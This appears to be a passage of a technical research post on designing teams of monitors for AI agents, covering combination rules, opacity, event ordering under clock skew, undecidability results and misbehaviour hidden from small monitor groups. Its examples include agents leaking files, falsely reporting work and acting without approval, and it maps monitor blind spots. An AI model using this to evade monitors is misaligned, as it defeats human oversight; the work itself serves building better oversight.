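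The confidential-file case has the same structure as the system where a lamp flashes instead of the fault. Each allowed trajectory can be cleared by at least one monitor, but no monitor recognises the forbidden one. Neither statement is true in the false-report case.

A system can be codiagnosable even if no single monitor catches every fault. Liu, Qiu and colleagues describe such a system in *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems*. A fault can happen in two ways, one that eventually produces a signal only monitor 1 sees and another that eventually produces a signal only monitor 2 sees, so each monitor alone would permanently miss some faults that the other would catch. Their definition of codiagnosability allows a small probability of failure, provided that it shrinks towards zero as the monitors wait. The chance that the revealing signal has not appeared after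 n steps is 0.8^n for one kind of fault and 0.7^n for the other, or about 1.2% and 0.08% after twenty steps.

### Alarms and vouchers

When the monitors send verdicts to one place, the combination rule determines which misbehaviour the team catches. Hamada and Takai (2024), in *Reliable decentralized failure diagnosis of discrete event systems using single-level inference*, describe the two standard rules for diagnosis. One reports a failure if at least one monitor does, and the other only if all of them do. For overseeing an AI agent, they can be put as follows:

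- **Any-alarm rule:** raise an alarm if any monitor is sure of a violation.
- **Voucher rule:** raise an alarm unless some monitor can vouch for the run, meaning that it knows the run is allowed.

The voucher rule is the one that needs unanimity, since it raises an alarm only if every monitor withholds its voucher. (Diagnosis researchers call the any-alarm rule disjunctive and the voucher rule conjunctive. In the related field of supervisory control, where a positive verdict means "allow this" instead of "fault", the names are the other way round.)

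The any-alarm rule can work without error exactly when every forbidden trajectory has a monitor that recognises it. Suppose the rule never makes a mistake. Then for each forbidden trajectory, some monitor reports a violation, and it would report the same for every other trajectory that gives it the same view. Since there are no false alarms, those trajectories must all be forbidden too, so the monitor recognises the violation. Conversely, if every forbidden trajectory has a monitor that recognises it, the rule makes no errors when each monitor reports exactly the violations it recognises. The same argument with "allowed" and "forbidden" swapped shows that the voucher rule can work without error exactly when every allowed trajectory has a monitor that can clear it.

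In the confidential-file case, the file monitor can confirm that a run is safe if the agent read an ordinary file, and the destination monitor can do so if the data stayed inside the company.

| Trajectory | File monitor vouches | Destination monitor vouches | Any-alarm rule | Voucher rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1: confidential, outside (forbidden) | No | No | No alarm | Alarm |
| r2: confidential, inside | No | Yes | No alarm | No alarm |
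| r3: ordinary, outside | Yes | No | No alarm | No alarm |
| r4: ordinary, inside | Yes | Yes | No alarm | No alarm |

The any-alarm rule misses r1 because neither monitor ever observes enough to establish a violation. Having the file monitor report every confidential read would not solve the problem, because it would cause false alarms on r2. The voucher rule classifies all four trajectories correctly, and each monitor sends only one bit.

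This matters for AI monitoring because a natural way to combine monitors is to act on the most suspicious one. *FinHarness*, for example, takes the higher of two monitors' scores. Raising an alarm when the higher score passes a threshold is the same as raising one when either score passes it, which is the any-alarm rule. If neither monitor's view is enough to show that a run is forbidden, this rule will make errors at any threshold.

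A mistaken voucher can suppress a correct alarm under the voucher rule, whereas mistaken silence under the any-alarm rule does no harm if another monitor reports the violation. Monitors can also crash or lose their connection, which may cause a missed violation under the any-alarm rule or a false alarm under the voucher rule. Hamada and Takai study how to design teams that still detect every failure when only k of the n verdicts arrive. In a live system, vouchers may also arrive late, because negative codiagnosability lets a monitor vouch only for what happened at least D steps ago.

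A voucher also covers only one of the rules the agent must follow. A monitor that sees an ordinary file can vouch that the agent didn't leak a confidential one, but seeing that file doesn't show whether the agent deleted a database. Wang and colleagues handle this by separating faults that some site can recognise when they occur from faults that some site can confirm didn't occur. They give an example with one fault of each kind, which no single decision rule could handle. A company could likewise use the any-alarm rule for database deletion and the voucher rule for leaks.

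### Comparing combination rules

Neither rule is better in general. The voucher rule succeeds in the confidential-file case, where the any-alarm rule fails, and the reverse is true in the system where a lamp flashes after the fault. *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2022) reports that after the second of the two rules appeared in supervisory control, researchers took five years to show that neither handles every case the other does, because they had to find examples by hand.

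Ritsuka and Rudie replaced this search with a test on the rules themselves. Rule B can solve every problem that rule A can if each monitor can translate its own verdict under A into one under B, without consulting the others, so that the outcome is always the same. If no such translation exists, A solves some problem that B does not.

For two monitors, the test shows that the any-alarm rule cannot be translated into the voucher rule. Under the any-alarm rule, there is no alarm when both monitors are silent, and either monitor could cause one by changing its verdict. Under the voucher rule, no combination without an alarm has this property. If one monitor vouches, only that monitor can change the outcome, and if both vouch, neither can change it alone. A similar argument rules out translation in the other direction.

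A rule with more verdicts can solve fewer problems. Tripakis and Rudie show that one-can-tell is equivalent to having monitors that answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", where at least one monitor answers "yes" or "no" and any such answer is correct. The monitors therefore never contradict each other. Ritsuka and Rudie find that this three-verdict rule solves strictly fewer problems than the any-alarm rule, which has two verdicts.

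This is because the three-verdict scheme gives no answer when every monitor is unsure. The any-alarm rule treats this case as "no alarm", and the voucher rule treats it as "alarm". Each default is safe if at least one monitor would have given a definite verdict in the opposite case. In r1, both monitors are unsure, but an allowed run would have produced a voucher, so the absence of one shows that the run was forbidden.

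### When separate verdicts are not enough

Both rules fail in the false-report case because neither monitor can ever judge a run alone. The any-alarm rule therefore never raises an alarm, and the voucher rule always raises one.

One bit from each monitor is still enough. The report monitor sends 1 if the agent reported doing the task, the deed monitor sends 1 if the agent did it, and the combination rule raises an alarm if the bits differ. This rule is called exclusive-or, or XOR. Of the sixteen ways to turn two bits into one decision, only XOR and its opposite work here. The opposite raises an alarm if the bits match, and it works if one monitor flips its bit.

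Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, explains that the standard rules are monotone, unlike XOR. Under a monotone rule, if one monitor changes its verdict towards "alarm", the decision can only stay the same or move towards "alarm". Under XOR, the same change can cause or cancel an alarm, depending on what the other monitor sends, so each bit is evidence but has no meaning as a verdict. Yin notes that control theorists have typically not considered XOR for this reason, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether XOR will work for a given system.

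Asking each monitor "does this look bad?" can therefore discard the information the team needs. A report monitor might correctly answer "I can't tell" every time, even though passing on the report, a single bit, would have let the team decide.

XOR is not a general solution either, because it fails in the confidential-file case. Across r1 to r4, each possible bit from each monitor is used exactly twice, so XOR must raise an even number of alarms, but the correct number is one.

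### Verdicts that take other monitors into account

A monitor can also give a conditional verdict. Wang and colleagues allow a site to give the verdict "Fault if no other site says No Fault". *Do What You Know* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2021) describes the corresponding verdict in supervisory control. A supervisor that is unsure whether to block an event can propose blocking it if it knows that another supervisor will overrule the proposal whenever the event should go ahead. The paper also renames the verdict "don't know" as "abstain", because a supervisor that gives it may still know something.

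Hamada and Takai describe a more general scheme in which each verdict has an ambiguity level, and the team adopts the verdict with the lowest level. A level 0 verdict is certain. A monitor gives a verdict at level 1 if, whenever that verdict would be wrong, another monitor would give the right one at level 0. Higher levels follow the same pattern. In the confidential-file case, a file monitor that detects a confidential read gives the verdict "forbidden" at level 1. If the data stayed inside, the destination monitor gives the verdict "allowed" at level 0, which overrides the file monitor's verdict.

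With enough levels, this scheme also solves the approval-count case. The reasoning builds up from the empty trajectory:

- A use monitor that sees no uses is certain that the run is allowed, so it says "allowed" at level 0.
- An approval monitor that sees no approvals says "forbidden" at level 1. If it is wrong, nothing happened, and the use monitor will overrule it.
- A use monitor that sees one use says "allowed" at level 2. If it is wrong, there was no approval, and the approval monitor will overrule it at level 1.
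- An approval monitor that sees one approval says "forbidden" at level 3. If it is wrong, there was exactly one use, and the use monitor will overrule it at level 2.

In general, an approval monitor that observes n approvals outputs "forbidden" at level 2n + 1, and a use monitor that observes k uses outputs "allowed" at level 2k. The verdict with the lower level wins. For abb, "forbidden" has level 3 and "allowed" has level 4, so the team's verdict is "forbidden". For abab, the levels are 5 and 4, so it is "allowed".

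The levels grow with the counts, so the monitors are in effect sending their counts in another form. No fixed list of messages would be enough. If the approval monitor sent the same message for one approval as for two, nobody could tell abb from abab by combining that message with a count of two uses.

In the false-report case, no monitor is ever certain, so there is no level 0 and the reasoning cannot start. The team can still detect a false report if each monitor sends a list of the states the system could be in and the combination rule keeps only the states on every list. For example, if the report monitor sends 10 and 11 and the deed monitor sends 00 and 10, the only state on both lists is 10, a false report.

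However, intersecting states can fail where ambiguity levels succeed. Suppose the model of the approval-count case has only the states needed to apply the rule, such as "all uses approved" and "too many uses". After abb, each monitor has to list both states, so the intersection also contains both, and the team can't tell which is true because the lists leave out the counts it needs. Takai and Yamamoto study this kind of intersection rule for fault diagnosis and find that it and the ambiguity-level approach are incomparable.

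| Combination rule | Confidential file | False report | Approval count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any monitor is sure of a violation | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Alarm unless some monitor vouches | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Alarm if two bits differ | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Verdicts with ambiguity levels | Works | Fails | Works, with unlimited levels |
| Intersecting lists of possible states | Works | Works | Fails |

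All five rules fail in the approval-order case, because they receive the same messages whether the approval came before the use or after it.

### Opacity

The opposite of diagnosability is opacity, which researchers usually study to protect secrets. Bollig defines an event as opaque to an observer if the observer never knows, at any point in any run, that the event has occurred. One of Bollig's examples is a system that lets observers see general activity, such as logins, but never lets them be sure that someone has opened a confidential file. In oversight, the secret is the violation and the observer is the monitor, so the company wants to avoid opacity.

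Diagnosability requires the observer to learn of every occurrence, and opacity requires it to learn of none, so a system has neither property if the observer learns of only some. For example, if the company gives at most three approvals in the approval-count case, the use monitor recognises some violations and misses others.

Opacity also depends on who is observing. The violation in the confidential-file case is opaque to each monitor but not to someone who reads both views, while the violation in the approval-order case is opaque even to that reader. Opacity only rules out knowing that the event occurred, so the observer may still be able to know that it did not, as the file monitor does when it sees an ordinary file. Bollig mentions a stronger version for attributes such as health status, under which the observer cannot learn whether the secret is true. The false-report case meets this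 standard for both monitors.

In *On Epistemic Properties in Discrete-Event Systems*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2024) say that most work on diagnosability and opacity assumes a single observer. They consider two and ask what one can learn about the other's knowledge. In their example, a control station sends messages to a robot only when it knows that the robot is in an area with a signal, and an intruder tries to work out when the station knows this. On the robot's shortest route, both observers see it cross the same bridge, so the intruder can tell that the station knows where it is. On a longer route, the station still learns that the robot has a signal, but the intruder can't tell that the station knows, because what the intruder sees also fits a different route on which the station would have been unsure. One could apply the same analysis to an AI agent in the intruder's position, to ask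 whether the agent can tell what its monitors have noticed.

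## Lost ordering of events, and checking detectability in advance

In the approval-order case, with a for the approval and b for the use,

Runs = {ab, ba} and Good = {ab}.

Both trajectories produce the same two logs, so even pooling the logs cannot show which event came first. Tripakis (2004) gives the same two-event example in *Distributed Observation Problems* and notes that even observers who record everything they see cannot determine the order.

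Separate logs can lose the order of two events when no single monitor sees both. Tripakis shows that, if every event appears in at least one log, two trajectories leave the same logs exactly when a series of swaps turns one into the other, each swapping neighbouring events that no single monitor sees both of. For example, suppose the approval monitor also logs c, the moment when the approval expires. Its log records the approval a before c, but swaps can move the agent's action b anywhere. The pooled logs are therefore consistent with bac, abc and acb, and only in abc did the agent act while the approval was valid.

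An event that both monitors log restores part of the order. Suppose both record the start of each new task. If the approval comes before a task's start in one log and the use comes after it in the other, the approval came first. An approval and a use within the same task remain unordered.

### What clocks and timestamps change

A shared clock solves the approval-order case. Bollig describes it as a tick that every observer sees at every step, so a monitor with nothing to report still records a blank. In ab, the approval monitor records "a, blank" and the use monitor records "blank, b". In ba, they record "blank, a" and "b, blank". Each monitor can now judge the run alone, but only because just two trajectories are possible. If the agent can also pause, an approval at step 2 fits both "pause, a, b" and "b, a, pause", and the approval monitor can't tell them apart. The two timed logs together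 still show the order.

A missing signal can also be evidence. In one of Bollig's examples, a machine emits the signal p at every step, except that an invisible error may replace one p. An observer with a clock notices the gap, but one without a clock sees an unbroken series of p's and never learns of the error.

Real clocks disagree slightly. *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (Ganguly and Bonakdarpour, 2023) studies monitors of industrial control systems whose clocks differ by less than a known bound, which standard synchronisation software can provide. It treats events closer together than the bound as concurrent, meaning that either could have come first.

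Suppose the clocks of the approval monitor and the use monitor agree to within 50 milliseconds. If the logs show the use 200 milliseconds before the approval, the agent broke the rule. If they show it 20 milliseconds before, the order is unknown. The logs can even show the events in the wrong order. For example, if the agent acts at 100 milliseconds, the approval arrives at 120, and the use monitor's clock runs 40 milliseconds fast, the logs will show the approval at 120 and the use at 140. A company that merges the logs by timestamp will then clear an agent that broke the rule. Software agents can act within milliseconds, so such errors may happen often enough to matter.

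Uncertain timing also makes the pooled logs harder to analyse. In one of Ganguly and Bonakdarpour's examples, a monitor adds two streams of numbers. At a given moment one stream could be 3 or 5 and the other 1 or 3, so the sum could be 4, 6 or 8. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of events. Two logs of ten events each, without timestamps, can be merged in 184,756 orders. To avoid listing them all, each monitor in their system simplifies the equations as far as its own observations allow and sends the others what remains.

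A company can also record order without relying on clocks. The approval system could issue a random code with each approval, and the tool could log the code that the agent supplies. A valid code in the use log shows that the approval came first, because the agent could not have known the code earlier. The code widens the use monitor's view, so that monitor can detect an unapproved use on its own.

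### One observer of every channel, or several separate observers

Distributed knowledge is what someone would know after reading all the monitors' finished logs. Someone who watches all the channels live may know more, because they also see how the events interleave. Chong and van der Meyden (2018), in *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security*, give this second kind of knowledge its own operator, K_G. It treats the group G as one observer who receives all the members' observations and actions in a single sequence. They prove that, for every member i of G,

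K_i φ implies D_G φ, and D_G φ implies K_G φ.

Chong and van der Meyden also show that K_G φ does not imply D_G φ. Their counterexample has the same structure as the approval-order case. An observer of two components knows which acted first, but each component sees only its own actions, so the order is not distributed knowledge. They add that the two kinds of knowledge are the same in synchronous systems, where the members share a clock.

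They prefer K_G because it survives changes to a system's design. Suppose a designer replaces one component with several that together do the same work. The group still knows whatever the original component knew in the sense of K_G, but that knowledge may no longer count as distributed knowledge. Similarly, a company that replaces one broad monitor with two narrow ones may lose information, even if the narrow monitors together see every event the broad one saw and pool their logs every night.

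The cautious choice between K_G and D_G depends on the purpose. A proof that a group cannot learn a secret should use K_G, which assumes that the members can watch together. A proof that a team of monitors will detect a violation from separate logs should use D_G.

### Whether pooled logs are enough is undecidable

A company would like to know before deployment which misbehaviour a given split will miss. A computer can check this only if the company gives it finite descriptions of Runs and Good. The standard tool is a finite automaton, a diagram with finitely many states and arrows labelled with events. The set of event sequences that such a diagram generates is called a regular language. Both sets in the approval-count case, (ab)* and (ab)*b*, are regular.

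With one monitor, a routine algorithm can do the check. It erases the events that the monitor cannot see, then tests whether an allowed run and a forbidden run can leave the same log. Tripakis proved in 2001 that the problem is undecidable for two or more monitors, meaning no algorithm correctly decides joint observability for every regular Runs and Good.

The proof uses a puzzle that the mathematician Emil Post introduced in the 1940s. Each tile has a string of letters on top and another below. The player lays tiles in a row, using each as often as needed, and tries to make the top strings spell the same sequence as the bottom strings. Wolfram Science's *Correspondence systems* gives this example:

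| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABB | B |
| 2 | B | BA |
| 3 | A | B |

The shortest solution is the tile sequence 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, which makes both rows spell BABBABABBABB. Post proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles, whether a solution exists.

The puzzle can be turned into a monitoring problem in which an agent chooses one or more tiles in turn. In an allowed run, the agent writes each tile's top string followed by the tile's number. In a forbidden run, it writes each tile's bottom string followed by the number. One monitor sees only the letters and the other sees only the numbers. Small automata can generate both kinds of run.

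If an allowed run and a forbidden run leave the same two logs, they use the same tiles in the same order, and the top strings spell the same sequence as the bottom strings, so the tiles solve the puzzle. Conversely, every solution gives such a pair of runs. (A tile with the same string on both sides would solve the puzzle alone, so sets containing such a tile need no further check.) An algorithm that decided joint observability would therefore also decide Post's puzzle, which no algorithm can do. With the three tiles above, pooling fails, but each run in the shortest pair that shows this has twenty events.

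People can settle particular cases even though the general problem is undecidable, as the approval-count case shows. A computer can also compare all runs of up to five events, then six, and so on. This search will eventually find a matching pair if one exists, but otherwise it never ends. Limiting the length of runs makes the search finite, but with ten kinds of event there are 10^20 sequences of length twenty.

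A more realistic assumption is that the agent can stop at any time, which makes every initial part of a possible run a possible run too. In *Decentralized Observation Problems*, Tripakis reports that when both Runs and Good have this property, the problem is still undecidable for three or more monitors, and leaves the case of two monitors open. In *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, Ritsuka and Rudie (2022) show that an algorithm for observation, diagnosis or control problems would yield algorithms for the other two. Control problems, where the monitors block bad actions instead of detecting them, are therefore also undecidable in their general form.

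### Conditions that a computer can check

Several narrower questions are decidable. Some of them are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for such problems can take exponential time.

| Question | One monitor | Several monitors with separate logs |
|---|---|---|
| Do the pooled logs always settle whether a run is allowed? | Decidable | Undecidable |
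| Can at least one monitor always tell? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Does the any-alarm rule, or the voucher rule, work without error? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Does at least one monitor learn of every fault within a fixed delay? | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Does the monitor never learn that the event occurred? | PSPACE-complete | One such check for each monitor |

One-can-tell is easier to check than joint observability, even though it is the stricter condition, because a run r that breaks one-can-tell can have a different matching run r_i for each monitor i. Each r_i has to match r only in monitor i's view, so an algorithm can trace the two runs through the automaton together, advancing both whenever monitor i sees an event.

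Joint observability fails only if a single run r′ matches r in every view. One of these runs can get ahead of the other by any amount. In the tile puzzle, the top row may be many letters ahead of the bottom row after the same number of tiles. The algorithm has to store the extra letters, and their number has no limit.

Tripakis and Rudie prove that an algorithm can check the one-can-tell condition in time

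O(p^(n+2) · m^(n+1)),

where p is the number of states in the automaton for Runs, m is the number for Good, and n is the number of monitors. With p = m = 10, this is 10^7 for two monitors and 10^13 for five. At a billion steps per second, and ignoring constant factors, the check would take a hundredth of a second for two monitors and almost three hours for five. Each extra monitor multiplies the time by 100. Larger automata quickly become a problem as well, since two monitors and a thousand states in each automaton give 10^21 steps, or about 30,000 years. These are upper bounds, and a particular case may be much faster.

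Tripakis and Rudie show that if the condition holds, monitors with a fixed amount of memory are enough, however long the run. They suspect, but do not prove, that no algorithm can construct such monitors in polynomial time. For the two standard combination rules, any-alarm and voucher, Tripakis shows that an algorithm can decide whether each rule works, and that if a rule works at all, it works with finite memory.

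To check whether one monitor can diagnose faults, the algorithm looks for two runs with the same observations, one with a fault at some step k and the other still free of faults at step k + D, where D is the permitted delay. Bollig uses this characterisation to show that the check takes polynomial time. The algorithm runs two copies of the model side by side, so for a model with 100 states it must consider 10,000 pairs of states.

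Checking detectability in advance is harder for a team of monitors than for a single one. *A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction* (Zhang, 2020) gives an algorithm that needs only polynomial memory, and cites an earlier proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard. It also corrects a published claim that an existing algorithm for teams runs in polynomial time, showing that it takes exponential time. The time grows exponentially with the number of monitors, so a check for two or three monitors can still be practical.

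Bollig proves that checking opacity is PSPACE-complete even for one observer. Two copies of the model are no longer enough, because the secret is safe only if every run that contains it has the same view as some run that doesn't. The algorithm must track every state that fits the observations so far. Bollig's construction can have about 10 million states for a system with 10 states, and about 22 trillion for a system with 20. The algorithm saves memory by generating these states as needed instead of storing them all.

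To show that the problem is this hard, Bollig describes a system that secretly chooses between two branches. The private branch can output any string, while the public branch outputs only strings that a given automaton accepts. An observer can never be sure the system took the private branch exactly when the automaton accepts every string, and deciding whether an automaton does so is known to be PSPACE-complete.

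### How synchronised observation helps

With a shared clock, joint observability is decidable too. If two runs look the same to all the monitors, they look the same at every step, so an algorithm can advance them together without storing extra events. Combined, the monitors' timed logs contain everything a single observer of all their channels would see, so the team problem reduces to the routine one-monitor problem.

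Bollig proves a more general result for observers that share a clock and remember everything. An algorithm can check any property of a finite-state system expressible in a standard logic of time and individual knowledge, including "this monitor knows that the other one knows". The check can require an enormous amount of computation, because each further layer of knowledge about knowledge can add another exponential.

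Communication during the run can have a similar effect. Tripakis reports earlier work in which observers exchange messages while the system operates, and the problem becomes decidable if the network delivers every message in order and within a fixed time.

### The objection that an AI agent is not a small automaton

All these algorithms need a finite model, and nobody can write down a language-model agent as an automaton with ten states. Bollig distinguishes between white-box models, which accurately reflect the system; grey-box models, which leave out or blur details; and black-box systems, which have no reliable model. Any model of a language-model agent is at best grey-box. This is a serious objection, but it affects the two possible results of a check differently.

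If the check finds an allowed run and a forbidden run that look the same to every monitor, and the real agent can produce both, the monitors have a gap. The two runs are enough to establish this, even if the model was crude. The company can confirm the gap by scripting both runs in a test environment and comparing the logs. Xu's test with two customers' data demonstrated a gap in this way.

If the check finds no such pair, that proves nothing about the real agent when the model leaves out some of what the agent can do, because a missing run may match a run of the opposite status. The check can also miss a pair if the model distinguishes two events that the monitors' real logs record in the same way.

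Control theorists have looked for conditions under which results about a simplified model carry over to the original system. One such condition is observation consistency. *A Note on Undecidability of Observation Consistency for Non Regular Language* leaves open whether an algorithm can check it for regular languages. Miao, Komenda and colleagues, in *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, prove that no algorithm can, even with only five kinds of event. So there may be no general way to check whether a simplification meets this condition, even when the original system is a finite automaton.

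A more promising approach is to let Runs contain every sequence the agent could produce, along with some it could not. A clean result then carries over to the real agent. The extreme version allows every sequence of events, which suits language models fairly well because they sample their output and can in principle produce almost any series of tool calls. The reliable limits on sequences usually come from the software around the language model, such as a tool that cannot run without approval, and engineers can describe that software much more easily than the language model itself.

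Treating every sequence as possible also makes joint observability easier to check. Tripakis considers the case where Runs contains every reordering of its runs by the swaps described above, as it does when every sequence is possible. The pooled logs are then enough exactly when these swaps never change whether a run is allowed and a single observer of all the logged events could always tell if it is allowed. An algorithm can check both conditions for regular languages. "No more uses than approvals" passes this test because only the totals matter. "Approval before use" fails it, whatever the agent is like, so a company that wants to enforce this rule needs one monitor that sees both events, accurate enough clocks, or something like the approval code.

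Such a broad model can give false warnings, because a matching pair may include a run that the agent could never produce. The company then has to check whether both runs can occur. The list of events must also be complete. If the agent can perform the action through a tool that neither monitor logs, a clean result for the logged events does not cover uses of that tool.

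## Misbehaviour hidden from every small group of monitors

A monitor can be useful without being certain, and its usefulness depends on how common each kind of run is. Suppose that, in the confidential-file case, the agent reads a confidential file in every bad run and in 10% of ordinary runs. A file monitor that flags every confidential read will catch all the bad runs and raise a false alarm on 10% of the ordinary ones. Measuring a monitor's usefulness in general requires two probability distributions, one over allowed (ordinary) trajectories and one over forbidden (bad) trajectories.

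### The limit on any one monitor

For each possible view v, let P(v) be its probability in an ordinary run and Q(v) its probability in a bad run. The total variation distance between the two distributions of views is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

where the sum runs over all views. Let the detection rate be the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate the share of ordinary runs that it flags. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, proves that

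detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q),

and that the best possible monitor reaches this limit. The proof is short. A monitor flags some set of views, and its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate is the sum of Q(v) − P(v) over that set. The sum is largest when the set contains exactly the views that are more common in bad runs, and it then equals the total variation distance. Tossing coins to decide doesn't help, because it only averages over sets.

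For the file monitor, the distance is ½(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.9, and flagging every confidential read achieves it. If the views have the same distribution in ordinary and bad runs, the distance is 0, so a monitor that catches 30% of bad runs also flags 30% of ordinary ones, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Xu's limit on balanced accuracy is the same bound in another form.

Even when the distance is large, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms if bad runs are rare. If one run in a thousand is bad, the file monitor flags about a hundred ordinary runs for every bad one it catches.

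The bound also covers monitors that pool their views. Their limit is the distance between the two distributions of their combined views.

### Hidden from every pair, obvious to all three

Two distributions over trajectories are k-wise indistinguishable if the combined views of every group of at most k monitors have exactly the same distribution under both. *Bounded Indistinguishability and the Complexity of Recovering Secrets* (Bogdanov, Ishai and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea for cryptography. In oversight, it means that no group of at most k monitors can tell the two distributions apart better than chance, even if its members pool everything they see.

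The smallest example that goes beyond pairs has three monitors, each of which sees one bit.

- Ordinary runs are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4.
- Bad runs are 111, 100, 010 and 001, each with probability 1/4.

Ordinary runs have an even number of 1s and bad runs have an odd number. Monitors 1 and 2 together see one of four patterns, and each pattern is part of an ordinary run if the third bit has one value and a bad run if it has the other.

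| Monitors 1 and 2 see | Monitor 3's bit in an ordinary run | Monitor 3's bit in a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

Each pattern has probability 1/4 in both kinds of run, so the pair's total variation distance is 0. The same is true for the other two pairs. All three monitors together can count the 1s and always identify the kind of run correctly. Similarly, if three switches control a lamp, someone who can see only two of them cannot tell whether the lamp is on.

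The argument works for any number of monitors n. Whatever pattern n − 1 of them see, one value of the remaining monitor's bit makes the number of 1s even and the other makes it odd. Each pattern is therefore as likely in one kind of run as in the other, so the combined observations of any n − 1 monitors give no information about which kind of run occurred, while those of all n identify it with certainty. With two monitors, this is the false-report case with its four trajectories made equally likely within each kind.

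Misbehaviour can stay hidden even when the monitors' views don't look random. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that one can write each string twice, so that six monitors see 000000, 011011 and so on. Monitors 1 and 4 then always agree, which would be very unlikely if the bits were independent. But they agree in both ordinary and bad runs, so their agreement is no evidence of misbehaviour, and every pair still learns nothing about which kind of run it is.

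### The same structure as a shared secret

Cryptographers build such distributions on purpose. In a secret-sharing scheme, a dealer splits a secret into pieces, called shares, so that small groups of people learn nothing about the secret from their shares but large enough groups can recover it. To share one bit among n people, the dealer can give them random bits whose sum is even if the secret is 0 and odd if it is 1. Bogdanov and colleagues observe that any pair of k-wise indistinguishable distributions, together with a function that distinguishes them, is a secret-sharing scheme for one bit. In oversight, the secret is whether the run was bad, the shares are the monitors' views, and the function is the combination rule, so the scheme's secrecy prevents the company from detecting a bad run with a small group of monitors.

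Shamir (1979) gave a scheme in which the dealer can set the number of shares needed to recover the secret (the threshold) below the total. For a threshold of two, the dealer draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each person a different point on it. One point is consistent with every possible secret, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret. Curves of higher degree give higher thresholds. The dealer does the arithmetic modulo a prime number so that every secret remains equally likely to someone with too few shares.

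In the parity example, each view is a single bit, so the monitors can pool everything with very short messages. In Shamir's scheme, each share is a large number, so they cannot. Sun and Wootters (2026), in *Improved Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*, study how much an outsider can learn about the secret by collecting a few leaked bits from every share. They prove that if the threshold is above half the number of shares, any fixed number of bits per share reveals an amount that shrinks exponentially as the number of shares grows. For one bit per share, this remains true for thresholds slightly below half. These results hold whichever yes-or-no question about its share each leaked bit answers.

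If a large team's views had this structure, the full views of just over half the monitors would be enough to tell whether the run was bad, but short verdicts from all of them would be almost useless.

### What a combination rule can detect

Suppose each monitor sends one bit and a combination rule f turns the n bits into a decision. Only some rules can detect misbehaviour that is hidden from large groups of monitors. Bogdanov and colleagues show that whether a rule can do so depends on how well polynomials can approximate it.

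The ε-approximate degree of f is the smallest degree of a polynomial p with |f(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε for every string of bits x. For example, the three-monitor parity rule equals

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃,

which has degree 3 because the last term multiplies three monitors' bits. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that these two statements are equivalent:

- Some pair of k-wise indistinguishable distributions exists on which the rule's alarm rates differ by more than ε.
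- The ε/2-approximate degree of the rule is greater than k.

One direction follows from the definitions. Each term of a polynomial of degree k involves at most k monitors, so each term, and therefore the whole polynomial, has the same average under both distributions. If f is always within ε/2 of that polynomial, the averages of f under the two distributions differ by at most ε. For the other direction, linear programming duality guarantees that a suitable pair of distributions exists whenever no polynomial of degree k stays that close to f. Parity separates the three-monitor runs perfectly, so every polynomial of degree 2 differs from it by at least 1/2 somewhere, and the constant 1/2 never differs from it by more.

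The OR rule raises an alarm if any channel shows a 1. It resembles the any-alarm rule, except that a 1 doesn't have to be conclusive evidence of a violation. In an example with ten channels, all ten show 0 in 90% of ordinary runs and 1 in the other 10%. In each bad run, exactly one channel, chosen uniformly at random, shows a 1. Each channel therefore shows a 1 in 10% of both ordinary and bad runs, so no single channel helps distinguish them. But OR catches every bad run, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

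OR has an approximate degree of about √n, so it can separate some distributions that are hidden from every group of up to roughly √n monitors. When the distributions are hidden from every group of some larger size k, the difference between OR's detection and false-alarm rates is at most about e^(−k²/n), ignoring constants. With 10,000 channels, OR is therefore practically unable to detect misbehaviour that is hidden from every group of several hundred monitors, however the company sets up each monitor's bit.

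The square root comes from a limit on how steep a polynomial of a given degree can be. OR treats all channels alike, so one can average an approximating polynomial over all reorderings of the channels and get a polynomial in a single variable, the number of 1s. This polynomial must be near 0 when there are no 1s and near 1 at every count from 1 to n, so it has to climb steeply between the counts 0 and 1. Thaler's *The Polynomial Method Strikes Back* treats the equivalent problem for AND with Markov's inequality, which states that a polynomial of degree d that stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 has a slope of at most d² there. Rescaling the counts 0 to n to that interval makes the slope of the climb at least proportional to n, so d² must be at least proportional to n. Chebyshev polynomials are about as steep as the inequality allows, and they can be used to approximate OR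 with a degree of about √n.

Other rules can detect more deeply hidden misbehaviour.

| Combination rule | Largest groups that misbehaviour can be hidden from while the rule still detects it |
|---|---|
| Alarm if any bit is 1 (OR) | About √n |
| A flowchart that reads one bit at a time, with a number of endpoints polynomial in n | At most about √(n log n) |
| Alarm if most bits are 1 (majority) | A constant fraction of n |
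| Alarm if the number of 1s is odd (parity) | n − 1 |

The table gives the best case for each rule. Parity makes no errors in the parity example or the ten-channel example, because in the latter every bad run has a single 1 and every ordinary run has none or ten. But small changes can make it fail. With eleven channels, it would also flag the ordinary runs in which every channel shows a 1, and if bad runs had two 1s instead of one, it would miss them all. A company would therefore have to know what bad runs look like before it could choose the right rule.

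### When one more monitor makes all the difference

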